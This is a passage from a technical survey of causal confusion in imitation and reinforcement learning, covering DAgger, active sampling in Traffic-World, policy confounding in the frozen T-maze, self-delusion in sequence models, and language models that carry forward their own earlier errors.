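| Clone, one reading | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Clone, two readings | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Clone with filter | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| de Haan and colleagues' method, 100 trials | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Wen and colleagues think the trial-based method did badly because it couldn't cleanly separate these observations into factors. With the adversary but not the second penalty, the hopper's policy predicted the expert's actions about ten times less accurately than the plain clone, but scored 683 to the clone's 293. On camera images, the filter brought no significant improvement.

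DAgger does well here because it changes the data. As Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, explains, the past actions in a recording are the expert's, so repeating them is usually sensible. In use they are the learner's own, including its mistakes. Training on the learner's own attempts shows it what repeating those leads to. (Learners can also create misleading correlations in their own data, as the frozen T-maze will show.)

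DAgger does not always fix this problem. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests. Its median error on held-out expert flights was only 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the previous command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image changed it by 0.01, so the policy barely used the camera. A policy retrained without the previous command copied the drone's measured velocity instead and still completed no missions. One round of DAgger raised success to 21.1% of 180 missions, but a second round gave only 12.8%, and both policies still copied the previous command on expert flights.

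Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trace such failures to training data that covers too few of the possible histories. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit code and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. When they also trained the network to report that number, it became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Learning to count presses in the recordings didn't carry over to the robot's own attempts because the recordings contained too few similar histories. They instead show the policy only a few key frames, such as the moments when it pressed a button, which makes successful and clumsy attempts look more alike. On real robots, this gave a 70% higher success rate than the best alternative.

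### Traffic-World and the informative minority

The rare frames that contradict a shortcut are often already in the log. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a learner can make better use of them. The learner estimates each action's future reward from a fixed log, so it can again be wrong about what an action leads to. A penalty holds down its estimates for actions the log doesn't contain.

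In Traffic-World, an agent drives a car on a small grid and has to pass a traffic light to reach a goal, usually with other cars in front. A tile in the corner acts like a brake light, turning yellow whenever the car ahead has stopped. The traffic light stays green in most of the 7,000 episodes. In some, it turns red while the agent is queuing behind another car. The agent is at the front of the queue at a red light in only a couple of episodes. Stopping when the tile is yellow and moving otherwise is the best choice for 98% of the data.

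The other 2% would barely affect an average over similar episodes, so Gupta and colleagues built four test scenarios. One has a green light, a clear road and a yellow tile. Another has a red light, a clear road and no yellow tile. In the other two, the agent starts in traffic. The light turns red as the agent arrives in one and stays green throughout in the other.

With uniform sampling, where every logged step is equally likely to enter a training batch, the learner eventually solved the task, but it took four times as many training steps as on the same kind of data without the tile. A batch of 512 logged steps contains only about ten from the informative 2%, and at first the errors on the other 500 dominate the training. Once those errors are small, the rare cases account for most of the remaining loss, and training on them starts to correct the network.

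*Active sampling* makes this happen sooner. Gupta and colleagues train several networks at once and draw each logged step with a probability proportional to how much the networks disagree about the value of an action there. Another version uses the size of the prediction error instead. The method resembles reweighting but needs no propensities or target policy. In Traffic-World, learning with active sampling was about as fast as learning with uniform sampling when the tile was absent, though results with prediction error varied widely between runs. The right examples also received high scores, with steps where the agent moved forward despite a yellow tile ranking around the 98th percentile for disagreement.

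Active sampling sometimes only sped up learning and sometimes also improved the final result. In a maze task, 6,000 episodes had the goal in the top right corner and 200 had it somewhere random. Active sampling reached uniform sampling's best result in half the steps, but both ended up about equally good. In Enduro with the previous action on screen, active sampling reached a score about 40% higher, and it beat uniform sampling even with 70% of the data. However, the team chose Enduro deliberately after trying 20 Atari games and finding this kind of confusion in only a few.

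Stopping early is therefore risky. In the maze, a test set with the same mix of goals as the training data would have shown no further progress after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, even though the learner was still improving on the random goals. Active sampling is also risky in noisier settings, where some steps have a large error because their outcome is random, and the learner learns nothing from sampling them more often.

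Neither kind of sampling can help if Traffic-World's log contains none of the informative minority of steps, those on which the tile and the traffic rules indicated different actions. No weighting of the log could then favour the right answer, just as with a ball controller that never deviates from its rule. The networks might all rely on the tile and agree with one another, so there would be no disagreement to reveal the problem. Someone would have to suspect the tile, as Gupta and colleagues could because they had put it there, and then collect new data or bring in knowledge from outside the log.

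Rebalancing can also work on real robots when the data includes a minority of examples that break the usual pairing. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot pulls a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. A method that traces failures back to individual demonstrations identified the horizontal pulls against a white background. After rebalancing, the robot succeeded 84% of the time against a white background.

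### Distracting cubes and human gaze

Two studies from 2025 apply these ideas to robot arms and to driving. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-armed robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table, always in the same places. A standard imitation method called ACT succeeded in 89% of attempts with these cubes present, but in only 23% when they were removed. Without them, the robot still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts but often failed to lift it or hand it over.

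Their method, Causal-ACT, adds de Haan and colleagues' random masks to ACT and uses 50 trials to choose one. It succeeded in 96% of attempts with the extra cubes and 82% without them. But the mask covers 153,600 image features, and 50 trials are too few to establish which of them matter. A randomly chosen mask achieved 48%, so much of the gain came from training with parts of the input missing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also don't state whether the cubes were on the table during the trials. If they were, relying on them would not have lowered the success rate, so the trials could hardly have revealed that reliance.

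Whether ACT was confused about causes is also debatable. Cubes that never move can't predict which action comes next, so the network may just have failed on an unfamiliar image. Either way, the demonstrations never showed the table without the cubes. Varying the number, colour and position of the cubes in the demonstrations raised ACT's success rate to between 34% and 91%, and the rate was highest when nearly empty tables were common.

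*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses where experts look, which is outside knowledge they supply without effort. An eye tracker recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. During training, an extra term in the loss penalises the network when the parts of the image that activate it most differ from those the person looked at. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

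The study reports scores rather than success rates. GABRIL improved on plain cloning by an average of 13% in the ordinary games and 27% when the previous action was shown on screen as a number. Players have no reason to look at that number, so training with their gaze steers the network away from it. This only partly repairs the damage. In DemonAttack, adding the number cut the plain clone's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL brought it back to 437. In CARLA, GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. However, driving scores can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models given only the car's own motion and its route have achieved competitive scores.

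Gaze shows where an expert looked, but not whether the network uses that part of the image to detect road conditions or to infer what the car was just doing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed to prevent copycat behaviour, which is most severe when an expert's actions change slowly.

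## An agent that biases its own training data: the frozen T-maze

A driver's recordings are fixed before anyone trains a network on them. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and changes its policy to earn more of them, so the agent is its own logging policy. This lets it correct some mistakes, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and get less reward than it predicted. But a successful agent also settles into a few routes, and its training data then covers little else. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a small maze to show that this narrowing can teach an agent to rely on a misleading correlation.

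### How position gives away the signal

At the entrance to the maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees its position at every step but the signal only at the entrance. Its network receives a stack of recent observations, so the signal is still available when the agent has to choose a goal.

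An agent that wanders about needs that signal, because it could be anywhere in the maze after seeing either colour. A simplified map shows what changes once it has found the shortest routes (S is the entrance and # is ice, which is absent during training):

```
>  >  >  #  >  >  GREEN GOAL
S  .  .  .  .  .
>  >  >  #  >  >  PURPLE GOAL
```

The agent goes up and along the top when the signal is green, and down and along the bottom when it is purple. Other routes are just as short, but the shortcut works only if the two routes don't overlap. After the first step, an agent on the top route must have seen green. A network that uses only the agent's position therefore gets as much reward as one that also uses the signal.

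For the test, Suau and colleagues added the ice, which makes the agent slide between the top and bottom routes. An agent that still used the signal could cross back with a few extra steps. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) could no longer pick the right goal, and their average return fell. Yet the place where an agent lands after sliding from the top route was also reachable in the original maze, by moving down twice.

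To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers fed the network the same observations twice, swapping the signal the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, the agent had learned the correct rule, and the swap changed the probabilities a great deal at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps, the agent had lost that rule, and the swap mattered only at the entrance.

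### Policy confounding, in words and symbols

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. A policy affects both what the agent observes now and what happens to it later, which can create a correlation between the two that another policy would break. *Out-of-trajectory generalisation* is the ability to do well in the same environment when off the usual routes. In Suau and colleagues' example, an office robot fetches coffee by a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, and it comes back with a photocopy.

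Let s be the full state, which in the maze includes everything the agent has observed and done so far. Let Φ(s), the *state representation*, be the part of s that the network uses. Φ is *Markov* if it predicts the reward and the next representation as well as the full state does, for every state and action. It is *π-Markov* if this holds for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Signal and position together are Markov. After the first step, position alone is π-Markov under the settled policy, but not under a policy that wanders.

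A representation is confounded by π if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) or Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

where R is the reward. In the hospital, do( ) set the treatment. Here it sets the variables in the representation, such as the agent's position, and allows every history compatible with them, including those π never produces. Under the settled policy, an agent at the green goal always earns +1. If someone puts the agent there whatever the signal was, it earns +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation gets by with only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, the policy has confounded it.

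Both faults from the hospital example appear in the maze, one after the other. At first the network uses the signal as an input, but its data lacks variation because no trip with a green signal goes along the bottom. Once the network stops using the signal, the signal becomes a confounder, because it influenced both the agent's route and its reward.

### The other environments

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three environments and described a fourth as an illustration:

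| Environment | What the agent needs to know | Shortcut on its usual route | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-maze | The signal at the entrance | Position reveals the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other route |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key at the start of a corridor | Being near the door means having the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Its row and column, both always visible | The column is enough, because it never enters the bottom row | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |
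| Watch the Time | Its position | The clock reveals its position | None (illustration only) |

Diversion shows that the problem doesn't require hidden information or memory. In Watch the Time, as with the brake light, the policy makes an irrelevant variable useful.

The experiments compared PPO with DQN, the value-learning method from the Atari experiments. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just produced. DQN is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from another policy's data, and it draws training examples from a *replay buffer* of its own past steps. In all three environments, PPO's return in the altered version first rose, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN kept performing optimally in both versions long after it had settled, apart from an unavoidable drop in return when the path was longer.

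The difference comes from the data each method still trains on after its behaviour settles. Early on, both kinds of agent take many routes, so they get less reward if they ignore the signal. Later, PPO's batches contain only the usual trips, on which the signal makes no difference after the first step, so nothing in them would correct a network that drifts towards ignoring it. DQN's buffer still holds early trips on which the agent took the top route after a purple signal, so the signal remains relevant in its training data.

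### Old data, random actions and new starting points

This protection depends on how much the buffer holds. DQN coped with the ice when its buffer held 100,000 steps, but its performance there declined when the buffer held only 10,000. The other two environments gave similar results. A buffer discards its oldest steps first, and these agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000. The settings in the first version of Suau and colleagues' paper imply that training lasted about 100,000 steps, in which case the large buffer never discarded anything. In a longer run, it too would eventually fill up with the usual trips.

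Random actions can supply the missing trips instead. When DQN kept taking 10% of its actions at random, it coped with the ice even with the small buffer. When the environment replaced PPO's action with a random one 20% of the time, PPO's performance on the ice no longer declined. Randomness also helped in Diversion, but neither version solved Key2Door.

Figures from a later version of Key2Door suggest why. In the T-maze, two wrong moves take the agent from one route to the other, but in Key2Door, an agent that starts near the key has to make several wrong moves in a row to reach the door without it. If the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, it lacks the key on fewer than one in a thousand of its visits to the cell before the door. Replacing 20% of actions at random gives about that 90% rate when there are two possible actions, since half the replacements are correct by chance. Every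 action then has a reasonable propensity in every state the agent visits, but the data still contain almost no visits to the cell before the door without the key.

Starting some training episodes near the door would supply that state directly. Suau and colleagues changed the starting point only in the test, but Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied varied starts in training in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. In their simplest task, an agent walks from the tip of a cross to its centre. The four training versions each have their own starting tip and background colour, so on the best routes the colour alone is enough to identify the right move. PPO learned all four perfectly but failed on a white background.

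Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then discards those steps and trains the agent from wherever it ended up. In the cross, the agent then met every colour at every tip, and it generalised to the white background. In a larger task with four connected rooms, the method improved both PPO and DQN on 200 new layouts, though PPO did worse in training. Exploring throughout training covered more situations but helped DQN less. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate value estimates for situations the agent reaches only while exploring, since training on wrong targets can introduce new spurious correlations. Their tests used new layouts and colours, so the results are indirect evidence about how an agent behaves when pushed off its route in a familiar maze.

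### Training on the advantage

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that the *advantage*, a quantity commonly used in on-policy training, can weaken these habits. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be Q, the total reward that followed the action, or the advantage, which is Q minus V, the policy's average total reward from that situation. Engineers normally use the advantage because it makes training less noisy.

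Suppose the network uses only Φ(s), so V is an average over all the states it treats as the same. Suau proves that

advantage(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

Here P is the share of this state and action among all the cases that look alike to the network. When P is close to 1, the first factor is close to zero, so this state and action have little influence on training.

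The table applies this to the cell before the door in Key2Door, for a network that uses position and ignores the key. In this version, the observation shows whether the agent has the key. The agent should move right if it has the key and left if it doesn't.

| Case | Q, best action taken 50% of the time | Advantage | Q, best action taken 90% of the time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, moves right | 1 | 0.305 | 1 | 0.006 |
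| Key, moves left | 0.662 | −0.033 | 0.950 | −0.044 |
| No key, moves right | 0 | −0.695 | 0 | −0.994 |
| No key, moves left | 0.038 | −0.657 | 0.759 | −0.235 |

With Q as the score, every successful move to the right strengthens "go right from here" by a full point, however often the agent has already made it. Moving right without the key scores 0, so that mistake changes nothing. With the advantage as the score, the usual success scores 0.006 and the rare mistake scores −0.994, which is about 166 times as large in magnitude. But rarer cases don't always get larger advantages. Moving left without the key becomes rarer as the policy improves, yet its advantage shrinks in magnitude, from −0.657 to −0.235, because the second factor in the formula changes too.

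Suau acknowledges that subtracting V doesn't change the average update over unlimited data. The argument is about small batches, most of which contain no visit to this cell without the key. In those batches, training on Q repeatedly reinforces the habit, while training on the advantage barely changes it.

In the T-maze, Key2Door and Diversion, PPO agents trained on the advantage did well in both the normal and the altered versions, but agents trained on Q did poorly in the altered versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

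The PPO agents that failed in 2023 had also used advantages. According to Suau, they failed because most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which undoes the effect. For example, if a batch contained only visits to this cell with the key under the 90% policy, rescaling would raise the habitual move's advantage from 0.006 to about 0.33. In Key2Door, PPO failed the altered test with rescaling and passed without it.

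The signal-swapping check showed that agents trained on the advantage used the signal throughout the T-maze. They also kept taking varied routes, while those trained on Q settled on one route for each colour. The benefit may therefore come partly from more varied data, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of giving rare cases more weight. Training on the advantage also can't teach an agent anything about a state it never visits.

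The theorem requires Q to come at least partly from the rewards that actually followed each step. If the estimate of Q also comes from a network that ignores the key, the result no longer holds in this form. All three environments were designed to expose the problem, so Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks. Suau also says that the advantage does not guarantee a causal representation.

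### Does choosing its own actions protect an agent?

An agent can bias its own training data even when it learns on-policy, meaning that it chooses its own actions and learns only from the results. Some descriptions of on-policy learning could suggest otherwise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as generally simpler and more reliable than off-policy learning, and *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) links spurious correlations to off-policy learning from an old policy's data.

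This is partly right. The agent chooses its actions from its own inputs, so a model that receives all those inputs avoids the hospital's problem of unrecorded reasons. Fresh data also corrects mistakes about whatever the agent currently does. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes this point about language models, where reinforcement learning changes behaviour in the situations the current model reaches. Old data can mislead if it omits observations that the earlier policy used, as in the bear tasks.

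But the agent's earlier actions also determine what it observes later. In the T-maze, its first move links its position to the signal, and the link holds as long as the agent keeps to its usual route. New data can't correct the resulting mistake until something pushes the agent off that route. Older data helps protect against the mistake because it comes from a time when the agent behaved differently. Suau and colleagues leave open how often this matters outside small mazes, but they interpret some earlier findings as forms of policy confounding. These include game-playing agents that relied on the timer or background clouds, and simulated robots that failed when they started from unfamiliar postures.

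*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) shows that an on-policy agent can also go wrong without any settled habit. The agent has to keep a visible quantity near zero while a hidden one keeps pushing it away. It adds independent random noise to its actions, so they are not confounded in the way the doctors' were. The best policy that reacts only to the current observation performs just 10.4% worse than an ideal controller that sees everything. But the agent also learns a value function from what it sees, and the hidden variable's influence wrongly appears there as a steep penalty for being away from zero, so the agent reacts too strongly. On average, its updates push it away from the best reaction strength, 1.65, and stop only at 24.79, where it performs 35% worse than the best such policy. Six simulated agents that started at the best strength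 all left it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, giving the agent a memory didn't help, but making it count more steps of actual reward before relying on its value estimate did.

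## A sequence model that treats its own actions as evidence: the prize-or-frog game

Unlike the agents in the T-maze, which produced their own training data, some systems learn entirely from recordings of someone else and begin to act only after training. A *sequence model* learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with words. If the sequences record an expert's actions and their results, the model can also act by generating the action it predicts the expert would take. That action and its result are then added to the sequence the model uses to predict the next step.

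*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that imitating an expert can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly. The expert's actions are evidence about what the expert knew, and the model treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, although they aren't.

### Opening a box

The smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. In the recordings, an expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Each recording lists the box opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what was in it.

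When the model watches an expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the expert's chance of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the chance when the prize is in box 2. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model has to pick a box itself. Before any pick, it assigns probability one half to the expert opening each box, so it picks at random. It then applies the same calculation to its own pick and puts the probability of a prize at one, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

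The 1 and the 0 are wrong for a random pick, which has the same chance of landing on box 1 wherever the prize is. Treating the pick as an intervention removes that factor from the calculation:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Before the box is open, the second line leaves θ at one half, so the chance of a prize is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The contents still count as evidence, so a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

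Choosing between the two lines requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in that box, the recordings would look exactly the same, but certainty would be justified.

### Five arms

A wrong belief about a single box does little damage because the model has already made its pick, but when there are more choices to come, the belief affects them. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

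The box recordings don't include what the expert knew or any wrong picks, so they have both confounding and poor overlap. The slot-machine recordings have only the confounding, because the expert tries every arm.

The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when some other arm is. Arm 3 is three times as likely to pay out when it is the best, and a third as likely to fail to pay. The table gives the probability that arm 3 is the best after the model itself has pulled it once.

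| Result of the pull | Pull counted as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| Arm pays | 82% | 43% |
| Arm does not pay | 33% | 8% |

A model that counts its own pull as evidence rates the arm more highly even after a pull that paid nothing, because the factor of 6 from the pull outweighs the factor of ⅓ from the missing payout (6 × ⅓ = 2). The model is then more likely to pull the same arm again, and it counts that pull as further evidence. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each version. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run, chose a wrong arm 14 times in another, and chose a wrong arm 19 times in the third, collecting five payouts. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls in all three runs.

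These runs used exact probabilities. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with memory on the same expert and found that it closely matched the deluded calculation. They also tested three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. In each task, the expert knew the hidden fact. Networks that imitated the expert without this information did much worse than a network that was also given it. The researchers generated new demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap.

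In driving, imitators with the copycat problem also repeat earlier actions. They do so because they rely on a shortcut despite seeing everything they need, whereas in the prize-or-frog game even the best possible predictor of the expert makes the mistake.

### Corrections to the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, requires an expert during training who knows the hidden variable, which the model isn't shown. In each practice game, the model assigns probabilities to the expert's next action and draws its own action from them. The model's action goes into the record of the game. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. The model also learns to predict the results of its own actions in the ordinary way.

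In the slot-machine game, the arm the expert names after the model plays is related to the payouts but not to the first arm the model pulled. Over many games, the model learns to ignore its pulls and use the payouts. In the box game, half the boxes it opens during training contain frogs, so it learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

The procedure is close to DAgger, which engineers use mainly because imitators drift into unfamiliar situations. If nothing were hidden, a learner that predicted the expert exactly would gain little from DAgger. Ortega and colleagues point out that with a hidden variable, the bias remains however flexible the model is and however much data it has. DAgger solved the problem in all three of Vuorio and colleagues' control tasks.

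A fixed set of recordings can't provide such corrections. If the recorded expert pulls arm 1 and the model pulls arm 3, the recording doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given. Switching to another recording that begins with arm 3 doesn't help, because the best arm may be different there. This would be true even if the recordings contained every possible sequence. Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings alone as an open problem, and said that it needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

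Vuorio and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved under strong enough assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each recording, and each recording must be long enough for the expert to try every action in every situation infinitely often. An endless recording of the slot machine, for example, reveals the payout rates of all five arms. One can then infer the best arm from payouts alone and learn separately what the expert does when that arm is best.

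Their practical method replaces the endless recordings with exploration. The learner tries actions without knowing the hidden variable and trains one network to infer it from how the environment responds. That network then labels the expert's recordings, and a second network learns to imitate the expert given the label. The method matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third. It doesn't need an expert available to query, but it does need access to the real environment.

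### When the error disappears

If the expert chose actions using only what the recordings contain, P(a | θ) is the same for every θ given the recorded history. It then cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the two formulas give the same result.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that illustrates this case. The expert in its slot-machine task was UCB, a standard algorithm that picks arms from the record of earlier pulls and rewards, so its pulls carried no information that the record lacked. A small language model that imitated 32,000 of UCB's games did about as well as UCB itself.

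The error can also be too small to matter. If the best arm gave a prize 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single failure would outweigh the factor of six from the pull. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions when the expert acts consistently and the environment responds noisily, because most of the apparent evidence then comes from the actions. Their example is a human driver who slows down after hearing a forecast of ice. A car that imitates such drivers without hearing the forecast could infer from its own high speed that the road isn't icy.

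### Playing like a winner

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested self-delusion and a second failure in *Decision Transformers*, sequence models that learn from recordings marked with the reward the player eventually received. To make such a model play well, researchers prompt it to continue a game marked as a win.

The game for self-delusion is a padlock with fifteen switches. The player flips one switch per turn until all of them match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five vary from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A model trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits, but it has to guess the other five, and it predicts that its guesses will open the lock.

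Douglas and colleagues measured the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock had opened and the true chance. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures labelled, reduced this divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the missing digits. The expert recordings were still valuable, since a model trained only on random flips succeeded 0.05% of the time.

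The second failure, *predictor-policy incoherence*, can occur even when no fact about the environment is hidden. Consider a game in which the player lays down a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other game loses. Suppose the recorded players chose at random. A quarter of those who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners had started with a heart. A model asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

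But if this model started with a diamond, it would always add two more and win, because every recorded winner who started that way had done the same. Its first move is too cautious because it reflects how the recorded players went on to play, and the model would play better than they did. Overall it wins two-thirds of its games, when it could win all of them.

Retraining the model on its own wins gradually fixes this. The odds of starting with a diamond double with each retraining, so the probability rises from ⅓ to ½, ⅔, ⅘ and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that the same process reaches an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed game that ends in a win or a loss. The proof requires the overlap condition again, meaning that the starting policy must give every action some chance in every situation.

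They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible tic-tac-toe games, asked it to win against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The incoherence columns show the divergence between the model's moves when asked to win and its moves otherwise.

| Model | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, first | Incoherence, second |
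|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Play improved, mostly in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose. The theory guarantees a fall only in the limit, so the rise doesn't contradict it, but it does make it unclear whether greater coherence improved the scores.

### Would more text help?

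People write using knowledge that they don't put on the page, so a language model trained on their text can make the same mistake. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a model with no information about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess is now part of its context, where it looks like it was written by someone who knew who wrote the paper, and the model bases later text on it. Researchers disagree about whether training on much more text would fix this.

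Those who doubt it start from the fact that offline training rewards a model for matching the conditional probabilities in the data. As in the invented hospital, more data of the same kind only makes the estimates of these probabilities more precise. More varied data may not help either. If that hospital's log were pooled with the log of an otherwise identical hospital that treats patients by coin toss, the recovery rate for treated patients would be 0.55. That differs from the rate for treated patients at either hospital, and from the 0.65 that would result from treating everyone.

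The usual reply is that text, unlike most logs, contains explicit causal knowledge, such as explanations of why correlation isn't causation and descriptions of experiments and their results. People also learn most of their science by reading. A model with this knowledge might even predict what happens when a language model makes a choice instead of an informed person. In the box game, this would correspond to recording who made each pick. If the recordings included picks by people who were guessing, and marked them as guesses, ordinary conditioning would give the right answer of one half.

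The sceptics are right about any history that doesn't reveal whether the person acting was informed, and no amount of such data would help. Real text may not be like that, since writers often mention how they know something. The reply shows that the necessary knowledge is available in text, but not that a model applies it to sentences it has just generated.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for part of the reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a network to imitate an expert in a small artificial world with five variables, some of which affected others. The links changed in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn to see what it changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In training, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was either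 the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which were based on correlations.

So a model can learn a strategy of experimenting without running any experiments during training. This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the recorded actions here, unlike those in the prize game, didn't depend on private knowledge. The expert in the five-variable world learned the links from experiments that the imitator could also see.

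Explanations helped in a harder task, where the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the recordings could not show which of these mattered. Networks that also learned to predict sentences explaining the choice by shape later chose by shape when the three features pointed to different objects. Lampinen and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text, four worked examples of finding out which feature mattered. It could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

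### Language models that continue their own mistakes

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how a language model's earlier outputs affect its later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the scoring checked only the latest addition. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

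This differs slightly from the prize game because nothing about the task was hidden. The hidden variable may be the kind of writer. A history full of mistakes looks like the work of someone careless, who would most likely go on to make more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs should weaken this habit, because it rewards success at the task instead of a plausible continuation. The Qwen3 models trained this way to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer a second explanation, that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns and they work out each answer afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without such training.

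The second explanation can't account for a result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), which inserted errors into models' reasoning partway through. Average success rates fell by 78.1 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7 points for larger ones. The exception was R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, which was much better at recovering from the errors. R1 differs from the other models in more than its training, so this is only suggestive evidence that the training helps.

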